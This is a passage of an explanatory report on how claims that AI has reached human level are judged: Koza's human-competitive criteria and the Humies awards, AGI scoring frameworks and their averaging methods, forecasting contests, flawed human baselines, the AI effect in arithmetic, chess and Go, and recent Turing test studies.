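The record also depended heavily on computing power. Koza's group produced 28 of the results between 1987 and 2002, using five successive computer systems. The first system produced none of them, and the last, which was 13,900 times as fast, produced 12. The two new inventions, which improved on standard industrial controllers, came from a run of almost 29 days, while the group's runs usually took three to four days. Since old patents don't change, the growing number of matches to them reflects faster machines and better use of them, not any change in people.

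These totals have some weaknesses. Koza made the list himself, and a large share of the entries are his own group's work. The criteria are independent of AI research, but Koza applied them as a researcher in the field. He also names the relevant patents without specifying which of the eight criteria each result meets, and for some results this isn't obvious. For example, a circuit that does the same job as a patented one in a different way is not the patented invention, so it presumably qualifies as equal to an achievement of its time or as a new invention.

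Others also apply Koza's criteria. Since 2004, an annual conference on evolutionary computation has awarded prizes for human-competitive results, known as the Humies, though Koza was one of the five judges in the first year. Any evolutionary method is eligible, not just genetic programming. Entrants name the criteria they think they meet and argue their case, and a committee picks the winners. Kannappan, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners*, counted the criteria met by the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013. The average was between three and four. The most common criterion was publishability as a new scientific result, which 29 winners met, while only nine had competed successfully against people or human-written programs. Kannappan and colleagues disclose that two of them had won eight Humies between them, and that one of those two had also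 been a judge.

### From eight criteria to four

The Humies' 2025 call for entries still listed all eight criteria. The organizers replaced them with four for the 2026 competition, and both lists appear on the Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present* page. The table shows what happened to each old criterion and how many winners met it in Kannappan and colleagues' analysis.

| Criterion until 2025 | Winners meeting it, of 42 | From 2026 |
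|---|---|---|
| Patented in the past, improves on a patent, or patentable today | 10 | Only patentable today as a new invention |
| As good as a result that a journal once accepted as new | 20 | Gone |
| As good as a result in an expert archive | 8 | Gone |
| Publishable as a new scientific result | 29 | Published as new in a peer-reviewed journal |
| As good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem | 25 | Better than the latest human solution to a long-standing or previously unsolved problem of indisputable difficulty |
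| As good as an achievement of its time | 25 | Gone |
| Solves a problem of indisputable difficulty | 26 | Merged with the criterion on long-standing problems |
| Wins a contest or holds its own | 9 | Wins a contest |

The new list no longer includes the words "equal to". A machine could previously qualify by matching something people had already done, but now it has to produce something new, beat the best human solution or win. The organizers also changed their explanation of the arm's-length rule, which used to allow results that "replicate" earlier work and now mentions only improvements and new results.

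Campbell's filter would fail all four criteria. So would a soccer-playing program on Koza's list that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at the RoboCup competition in 1998. The filter, the soccer program and Campbell's skill as an engineer are unchanged, so the verdict changes only because the organizers chose a different standard.

The current Humies call for entries announces the revision without giving a reason, but the most likely one is that matching old human work no longer seemed worth a prize. The call also says that the judges will consider novelty and impact. The software researcher Martin Monperrus (2026) made a similar point in a blog post, arguing that "human-competitive" once described the frontier and is now the minimum for most digital tasks. He would rather ask at which tasks people can still compete with AI. That may be a better question for 2026,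 but the old achievements still equal the human work they matched.

Another new clause covers results that seem to owe most of their quality to deep learning rather than evolution. The judges will assess these by how they use evolutionary computation or what they contribute to the field. The issue had already come up in 2025, when the silver award went to a system in which GPT models wrote and revised optimization algorithms, according to *Volume 18, Issue 3* (2025) of SIGEvolution, the newsletter of the field's professional association.

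### A mathematical result from 2026

One 2026 finalist shows how the new criteria apply to mathematics. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2026) describes a system from the company Sakana AI that keeps a population of programs and uses language models to propose changes to them. The system scores the new programs, discards those too similar to earlier ones and continues from the most promising.

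One well-known packing problem is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. After trying about 150 programs, ShinkaEvolve found an arrangement with a total of 2.63598. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, had reached 2.63586 in 2025, and the best total before that was 2.634. If the circles fit, which anyone can check by arithmetic, the arrangement proves that the best possible total is at least 2.63598. It doesn't prove that no better arrangement exists.

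Lange and colleagues relied on the other two criteria because a packing is not a patentable invention and the paper appeared at a conference, not in a journal. They claimed that the packing beat the latest human solution to a long-standing problem, which seems right if one accepts that the problem is indisputably difficult. It beat the best human total by about 0.002, but the criterion sets no minimum margin.

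This criterion compares a result with the latest *human-created* solution, but machines have held the record for this problem since 2025. Another machine could therefore satisfy the criterion by reaching 2.635, even though two machines have already done better. The human standard will stay at 2.634 until a person improves on it. By contrast, the criteria for patents and new scientific results require an invention or discovery to be new compared with everything already known, including what machines have found.

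For the contest criterion, Lange and colleagues cited the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest, a 72-hour competition in which teams had to map an unknown maze. A human team called Unagi used ShinkaEvolve to rewrite part of its program for about $60. The solving time on mazes with 24 rooms fell from 127 seconds to 13, and Unagi won. It is less clear whether this meets the criterion, which requires the *result* to win. The winner was a team of people using ShinkaEvolve, and nobody knows where they would have finished without it. The judges made ShinkaEvolve a finalist but did not give it a prize.

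Koza's criteria can't settle who deserves the credit in such cases, because the arm's-length rule is meant to ignore how a result came about. In the packing example, Lange and colleagues built the system and chose the problem, language models generated the changes, and selection kept the ones that worked. The winning program combined techniques that people had invented, such as gradient-based refinement. Koza had a separate measure of the machine's contribution, the ratio of artificial to human intelligence in a result, and he thought genetic programming scored well on it. Kannappan and colleagues preferred the difference between the two, because many Humies winners had started from a great deal of expert knowledge. They cared whether the machine added something significant to what people put in, however much that was.

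The difference is easier to apply than the ratio. For the maze program it is the drop from 127 seconds to 13, and for the packing it is the extra 0.002 over the best human total. The difference is much harder to work out for a proof of a famous conjecture. Such a proof would easily meet the criterion on unsolved problems once experts or a proof checker had confirmed it. But a person may have suggested the strategy, and the system may have built on earlier mathematicians' partial results. Nobody can subtract these contributions from a finished proof. It seems best to rate the proof by Koza's criteria and separately credit each idea to whoever had it, as mathematicians do with joint work.

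### One result at a time

A program can produce a human-competitive result without being human-level. In the notation of this report, Koza's task set *T* contains a single task, which the researchers choose. They also choose which results to submit, so a list of 76 successes doesn't show how many runs failed. A person applying for a job, by contrast, is usually judged on more than their best work.

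Lange and colleagues present ShinkaEvolve as a general-purpose system because it also did well at competitive programming, mathematical reasoning and training language models. Those results show more breadth than a single filter does, but people supplied each problem and a way to score the answers. People did the same for Koza's 76 results, which came from many research groups. Each group had set up a search for one particular problem, so no single machine had all 76 abilities.

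## Which people, with which tools, set the human standard?

Koza's judges don't need to know how able people usually are to compare a circuit with a patent, but anyone rating a whole system does. Three recent frameworks use different standards. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind compared machines with percentiles of skilled adults. In 2025, a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, compared them with a "well-educated adult". In 2026, DeepMind proposed comparing them with a representative sample of adults who had finished upper secondary school.

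### How the choice of people changes the grade

Suppose a machine scores 70 out of 100 on a test. Adults in general average 50, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average) of 15 points. Professionals average 75, with a standard deviation of 10. The machine is 1.33 standard deviations above the average adult and half a standard deviation below the average professional. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, that puts it at about the 91st percentile of adults and about the 31st percentile of professionals.

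Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, turned percentiles of this kind into grades:

- *Emerging*: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- *Competent*: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- *Expert*: at least the 90th percentile
- *Virtuoso*: at least the 99th percentile
- *Superhuman*: better than everyone

With 70 points, the machine rates as Expert compared with adults in general, but below Competent compared with professionals. It would need about 88 points to rate as Expert among professionals.

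Morris and colleagues tried to settle such questions task by task. Above the Emerging grade, they compare a machine only with adults who have the relevant skill, so people who can't read English don't count when the task is to write it. This avoids a problem with Bostrom's definition of HLMI, whose "typical human" may not have the skill at all. But it leaves open how good people must be before they "have" a skill. The 90th percentile of cooks is much easier to reach if everyone who has ever made dinner counts as a cook than if only professionals do.

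Morris and colleagues seem to have misapplied their own rule. They rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but the rule calls for a comparison with people who know how to draw. Illustrators might have been harder to beat, since DALL-E 2 often gave hands the wrong number of fingers.

The top grade has a different problem, because the best score in a sample depends on how many people are in it. On a bell curve, the best of 100 people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. A machine at 3 standard deviations would usually beat everyone in the smaller sample, but about a dozen people would beat it in the larger one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, DeepMind's 2026 framework, uses the 99th percentile rather than the maximum for its most demanding example,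 partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its proficiency at them. However, their scale is not based on the scores of a sample of adults. They explain that full marks represent someone who has mastered every ability they test, which a college degree does not guarantee. Many graduates would lose points on their sample questions, which ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, the solution to a calculus problem and which of two musical notes is higher. A machine that scores 57% is therefore not 57% as intelligent as a typical graduate, and nobody knows what a typical graduate would score.

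DeepMind's 2026 framework calls for measuring people rather than describing them. It sets a minimum level of schooling, which in the United States would be a high-school diploma, because real-world situations often require abilities that people develop fully only as adults and sharpen through formal education. The framework doesn't specify which country the sample should come from, though the share of adults who finish upper secondary school varies greatly between countries and generations.

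### What the machines had to do

*Levels of AGI* rates breadth separately from performance. A chess engine can be Superhuman at one narrow task, while a general system earns a performance grade only by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues left out physical tasks. They didn't propose a test, because they thought choosing the tasks would need many organizations and disciplines. They expected the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are bad at some things.

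They therefore estimated the ratings from published descriptions and experience with the systems. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals Emerging AGI overall, judging them Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right.

The grades also help clarify older disagreements. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI because they could do so many different things. OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues place the first definition at Emerging and OpenAI's at Virtuoso, three grades higher. People could therefore agree about what the models could do while disagreeing about whether AGI had arrived.

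Hendrycks and colleagues did specify tasks. They took their list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by studying which test scores rise and fall together. It divides intelligence into broad abilities and those into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for machines and gave each one 10 of 100 points. The points for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, are split into 4 for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules.

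| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

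The zeros for storing memories come from tasks such as recalling the plot of a film that the user showed the system last weekend. Both models scored 4 for retrieval because they produced ideas and words fluently but often made up facts.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task and give examples instead of fixing a set of questions, and they leave people to do the grading themselves with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training a model on the questions. It also means two careful graders can reach different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept, and nobody has shown how far apart those totals would usually be. Many abilities are worth only 1 or 2 points, so small differences of judgment could add up.

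DeepMind's 2026 framework uses a different set of ten headings. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Speed, which is a tenth of Hendrycks's score, is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware, but the framework recommends measuring it as well.

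Researchers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that have never been public, and have an outside party check the results. They then give the same tasks to the human sample. Finally, they calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. DeepMind published only invented profiles as illustrations. Good tests for several faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, were still largely missing in March 2026.

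### How averages hide gaps

Hendrycks's total is an arithmetic mean, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. A machine that scores 100, 100 and 0 on three abilities averages 66.7, the same as a machine that scores 66.7 on all three. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, is 0 for the uneven machine and 66.7 for the even one. If the uneven machine's lowest score rises from 0 to 1, its arithmetic mean rises by a third of a point, while its geometric mean rises to 21.5.

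Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, pointing out that a system with a total of 90% and a zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Each ability can contribute at most 10 points, which works like the capped average for Atari games. The cap stops extraordinary strength in mathematics from counting extra, but ordinary full marks in mathematics can still offset a complete failure elsewhere.

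Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a stricter way to combine the same scores. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it uses the generalized mean

*M(p)* = [(*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*).

The number *p* controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses, and lower values penalize weak scores more. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. As *p* falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The arithmetic mean corresponds to Grace's competitive reading of "human-level", and the lowest score corresponds to her every-skill reading.

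The choice of *p* makes an enormous difference to GPT-5. Fourati, whose figures start from a total one point higher than the 57% in the table, reports these results:

| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Halfway (*p* = 0.5) | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

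Fourati prefers the last row because it doesn't depend on a single value of *p*.

The 16% mostly reflects a technical convenience. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so its true geometric mean is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth of full marks. With ten abilities, a replacement a thousand times smaller would cut the result roughly in half, to 8%, and one a thousand times larger would double it to about 31%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to choose between these values.

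The strict means also react strongly to small improvements. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storing memories and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean rises from 58% to 61%, while its geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. A jump that large might be right if memory is a bottleneck for everything else, but the formula would give the same jump for raising a zero in musical rhythm to 30%, if rhythm were one of the ten headings.

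To support the average over *p*, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% is to the 10–18% it scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles. Similarly, GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scores on a set of hard reasoning questions. This evidence is weak because it covers only two models, each on a different test, and the same models score far higher on plenty of other tests.

Fourati's more basic claim, that a complete failure at an essential ability should count heavily, is convincing, but it is hard to know which abilities are essential. A deaf professor would score zero for auditory processing, and therefore zero for general intelligence on a strict geometric mean. The arithmetic mean gives up to 90%, which seems much more accurate. But the arithmetic mean may be misleading for a system that forgets every conversation. No single formula handles both cases, because the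 right score depends on how much the other abilities rely on the missing one.

The problem also exists within individual scores. Hendrycks's score for auditory processing is itself a sum, in which GPT-5 gets full marks for recognizing speech and none for rhythm or musical judgment. Fourati shows that using a geometric mean of the parts would reduce the auditory score from 60% to near zero and the reasoning score from 70% to 19%.

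A profile with no total avoids some of this, although researchers still have to combine the tasks within each faculty. Being above the human median in all ten of DeepMind's faculties is also a harder standard than matching an average person, because few people are above the median in everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be. People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, and if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the proportion would be 1 in 11. A system just above the median in every faculty would beat about half of the sample on each one, but not the same half each time, and it would beat only about 1 person in 11 on all ten.

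### Which forecasters?

Forecasting shows how the choice of people can affect a real comparison. On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest to predict events such as oil prices and disease outbreaks. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, no AI had won it before. AI systems also came second and fifth among several hundred entrants.

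Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup, also compared bots with a team of ten professional forecasters in summer 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, because if the teams were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

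Despite the tie, either team might really be several points better, because the margin of error, estimated from the p-value, is roughly 6 points in either direction. But the result rules out a lead anywhere near the 20 points the professionals held in the second quarter of 2025. That lead had already fallen to 1.25 points by spring 2026, and the change between spring and summer was too small to mean much.

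Although the teams tied, the best individual forecasters in this comparison were people: four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. The team result also depends on which bots are included. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points per question below the professionals.

The cup's human entrants were a more mixed group. People choose to enter, and the Hindustan Times notes that they aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Many also take part only occasionally, which matters because forecasters earn points by being close to the right answer for as long as possible. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, gives an example from the summer 2025 cup. A bot that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 37th of 551 entrants, in the top 7%. It was also 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which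 put it in the bottom third of that group. The other 500 entrants all finished behind it.

The winner in September 2026 also finished ahead of the frequent forecasters, so infrequent entrants can't explain the win. But a cup rewards whoever did best over one season, which depends partly on luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies in the contest, compares such results to exhibition matches and says they don't establish that the machines are equal to people. The essay still concludes that AI is now close to human performance, which its writer had doubted a year earlier.

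A third comparison keeps the test the same and changes the people. ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, scores machines, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. In October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the best language model scored 0.101, already ahead of the median member of the public but behind the superforecasters, who scored 0.081. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this gap had probably closed. Anyone who used the public as the reference group could have declared machines human-level at least nine months before anyone who used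 superforecasters.

If the human standard includes cost, machines may have met it even earlier. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars.

### Which tools may people use?

The people in these contests often have help from AI. Top forecasters use it to find information and check their own analysis, and one told the Hindustan Times that he treats his company's system like another professional forecaster. A bot that ties with such people may therefore have matched people who were using AI. Without it, they might do worse, and the bot would look better by comparison.

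Morris and colleagues left open whether people should have such tools, and thought the answer might depend on the task. Their example is a self-driving car. Many new cars already warn drivers or brake for them. A self-driving car would replace one of these rather than an old car, so a test of whether it would make the roads safer should compare it with a driver who has those aids.

DeepMind's 2026 framework gives people and machines the same tools, but two problems remain. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Giving people a search engine too makes the comparison fairer, but it still doesn't test memory. A machine can also read a hundred pages in the time a person takes to read one, so the same time limit favors the machine.

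The two frameworks also treat the machine's own tools differently. The DeepMind researchers want to test the whole system, including any search engine or other software built into it, because that is what people will use and companies often don't reveal how the parts fit together. They accept the odd consequence that the same model becomes more intelligent when engineers give it better software. Hendrycks and colleagues think search can hide a model's unreliable memory for facts, and that a very large working memory can hide its inability to store anything permanently. A company choosing a product can ignore these weaknesses as long as the work gets done. Hendrycks and colleagues have the better case for claims about which abilities a machine has, though by the same reasoning a person with a notebook shouldn't get credit for remembering what is in it.

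Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that testing a machine alone against a person alone encourages companies to build replacements for workers. They would put more effort into measuring what people achieve *with* AI, while keeping tests of machines alone for quick checks and for cases such as self-driving cars. They admit that studies with real participants are slower and more expensive, and propose saving full studies for systems close to release.

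AI doesn't always raise the human score. Kulveit and colleagues describe a writing study in which non-experts came closer to experts when they used a language model to comment on their drafts. When the model wrote the drafts instead, experts did worse, because its text anchored their ideas. In other research, adding an AI teammate often made groups communicate and coordinate worse. So the score for people with AI depends on how they have learned to use it.

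If the reference group can use the machine being tested, its members can tie with the machine by copying its answers. Any difference in scores then depends on whether they improve those answers or make them worse. The comparison therefore measures what people can still contribute, which is useful to know about a job, but it doesn't show whether the machine has reached human level.

### How human baselines go wrong

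Even when researchers agree about the people and the tools, they still have to measure what those people can do. Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) and concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims about how people and AI compare. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, who studied company reports on dangerous capabilities, cite that review in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) when describing a common fault. Reports may describe a model as above the human average without making clear how expert the humans were.

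The simplest fault is testing too few people. If adults' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of a random sample of five will typically miss the true average by about 7 points. With 100 people, the typical error falls to 1.5. These figures assume random sampling, but the participants chosen for convenience whom Romero and colleagues describe may all differ from the average adult in the same direction.

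The best-known human baseline in computer vision came from one person. In the ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories the main object in a photograph belonged to. Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the contest, reported a human error rate of 5.1%, based on one annotator who practiced on 500 images before labeling 1,500. A second annotator, who practiced on 100 and labeled 258, was wrong 12% of the time. The winning program of 2014 had an error rate of 6.7%, between the two annotators' rates. But the lower figure became "the" human error rate, and in 2015 researchers at Microsoft announced that their program had surpassed it with 4.94%. Many of the categories were breeds of dog, which most people can't tell apart without training, so the 5.1% was closer to what a patient person can learn to do than to what people ordinarily do.

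Practice affected the Atari baseline, too. Mnih and colleagues gave their tester about two hours with each game, while the deep Q-network had the equivalent of about 38 days. This comparison is a reasonable test of whether a program can reach a certain score, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the program or the tester learns better, or of how well the tester would have played after another month.

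The people who set the standard also have to want to do well. Someone who earns a fixed fee for a long list of dull questions has little reason to think hard about the last fifty, while a machine doesn't get bored. Incentives can differ even when people volunteer. Human entrants in the Metaculus Cup shared $5,000 in prize money, while a separate contest for bots offered $50,000. Forecasters may care more about their reputations than a small share of $5,000, but a low human score can still reflect low effort, and researchers can't distinguish that from low ability unless they vary the reward.

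Some tests have an answer key but no measurement of how people do. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 questions from each of nine tests of social and everyday reasoning and gave them to 117 people recruited online. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a test that asks whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% they would have reached by guessing. One remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." It was labeled unsupportive in the answer key, but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

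A machine that scored 90% on these tests would have shown that it agrees with the people who wrote the answer key more often than other people do, even though the score would make it look far above human level. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective topics such as humor and morality, where this is most likely to happen. They also had people move sliders instead of picking an answer, which may have changed some responses. Their result is therefore not an estimate for tests of mathematics or programming. For questions with no objectively correct answer, however, their recommendation to compare a machine's answers with the whole spread of people's answers seems sensible.

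Better reporting would at least make such problems visible. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to describe who the participants were, how they were recruited, how researchers got them to perform, what they scored, and how their test differed from the machine's. If there was no human baseline, the company should explain why and offer another comparison. They wrote these rules for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but none is specific to those subjects.

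A newer problem is that participants may secretly use AI. When Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked online workers to summarize medical abstracts in 2023, they estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33–46% had used a language model. Suppose unaided people would average 60 on a test, but 40% of participants submit answers from a machine that scores 90. The "human" average is then 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 72. A different machine that scores 70 would fall below this baseline, even though it scores 10 points higher than unaided people. Supervising participants in person would prevent most of this, but it would make large samples more expensive.

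## Why do abilities stop counting as intelligence once machines have them?

Careful measurement can show how well people do a task, but not whether the task should count as a sign of intelligence. People have often stopped counting a task once machines could do it, a tendency called the AI effect. Arithmetic is the oldest example, but it doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because its reputation as a sign of intelligence began to fall well before machines could do it reliably.

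### How arithmetic lost its prestige

In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to calculate about 200,000 logarithms, to at least 14 decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. He had read Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, in which each worker does one small step, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. The historian Lorraine Daston describes his workforce in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*. A few distinguished mathematicians developed the formulas. Seven or eight people trained in algebra turned the formulas into step-by-step procedures. Then 70 or 80 workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did millions of additions and subtractions.

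The method of differences made this possible. The square numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and these differences grow by 2 each time. To find the next square, a worker adds 2 to 7 to get 9, then adds 9 to 16 to get 25. The worker doesn't have to multiply or even know what a square is. Logarithms don't follow such a simple pattern, but a formula that does can approximate them closely enough over a short range.

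Prony and Babbage called calculation mechanical when people still did it by hand. Prony remarked that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with the most limited intelligence. The English mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that a machine could replace these workers and designed his Difference Engine to do so, but it never got beyond a demonstration piece. The first calculating machine to sell in any numbers, the Arithmometer, dates from 1820, but its makers sold only 500 between 1821 and 1865. As late as 1933, according to a survey of calculating machines, scientists still mostly worked in their heads, with paper and printed tables.

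Stories about the childhood feats of Leonhard Euler and Carl Friedrich Gauss once treated quick mental arithmetic as an early sign of mathematical genius. Its prestige later fell, and by the 1890s calculating prodigies were performing in vaudeville. In that decade Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence research, tested two prodigies and set one of them against four cashiers from the department store Bon Marché. The prodigy lost to the best cashier at multiplying small numbers but beat all four on longer problems. Binet concluded that his subjects had remarkable memory and attention for numbers but were otherwise ordinary or even backward.

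Daston writes that calculating machines made human calculators seem more mechanical without making themselves seem more intelligent. Planning the calculations still clearly required intelligence. At Britain's *Nautical Almanac*, which published astronomical tables for sailors, the superintendent could once tell a single employee to "Do the Moon Transit" and wait a few months for the answer. After the office bought machines around 1930, the same job took six or seven people and 100 to 120 sets of instructions, which somebody had to devise.

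Operating the machines took unbroken concentration, which psychologists of the time considered the highest expression of consciousness. Employers nevertheless gave the job to women, mainly because they could pay them less. Low pay may have helped lower the status of calculation, along with the discovery that almost anyone could do it once it was broken into small enough steps.

### Chess and Go

Chess was also criticized as a test of machine intelligence before anyone had programmed a computer to play a full game. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025), Alan Turing was content with chess as a first test until 1949, when the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected that it was unimpressive because it followed fixed rules. They wanted to see a machine master language.

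Many AI researchers considered chess a strong test of intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and that it might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry.

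IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined around 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. Critics said it had won by brute force, without understanding the game. In 1996, after an earlier version won a single game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought but now realized that it didn't.

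Attention moved to Go, which has too many possible moves for Deep Blue's method to work. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat the best players, but AlphaGo did it 19 years later. It chose moves with the help of neural networks that had learned from human games and from playing against itself. People could no longer say that the machine just searched faster, so their complaints changed. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who followed the reactions, told Simmons (2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*) that people often seemed defensive and turned the conversation to what AI could not yet do. Monin added that people dismissed each new advance as only mimicry and pattern matching. Yet commentators had often said that computers would fail at Go because it required recognizing patterns.

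### Conversation

Turing answered critics such as Jefferson in 1950 with the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. His criterion was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as when the game is played with a man pretending to be a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the pass mark people often quote, fooling 30% of interrogators after five minutes, comes from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

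Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report the most thorough attempt so far. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, each of whom played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. A typical game contained only eight messages. Jones and Bergen first released the results of these five-minute games in 2025.

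Jones and Bergen tested two language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, with two prompts each. The short prompt included instructions that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with background such as recent news. The longer prompt added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, and GPT-4o with the short prompt.

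The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. At 50% they would be doing no better than guessing.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
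| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

The last column comes from a replication with 205 new participants and 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the replication used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators had three times as long and exchanged nearly three times as many messages per conversation, but they still could not pick out the person.

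The case for LLaMa is weaker than the case for GPT-4.5 because it depends on not finding a difference. Undergraduates judged LLaMa to be the human in 45% of 108 games, with a margin of error of about nine points either way, so they may be able to spot it as much as 64% of the time. But if interrogators choose GPT-4.5 over the person as the human 73% of the time, the two are distinguishable, and anyone who knew about the pattern could win by reversing their first impression. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so a successful machine may be above average. They add that the human witnesses might have matched it if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

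Prompting a model to adopt a persona may go against the spirit of Turing's proposal. Gonçalves argues that Turing meant to exclude machines built specifically to pass the test, and cites a 1951 broadcast in which Turing called it a gross form of cheating to arrange a machine's education so that it led to a result planned in advance. A prompt that tells a model to use slang looks a lot like this. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that further training could produce the same behavior without a prompt. Gonçalves does accept that language models can now pass.

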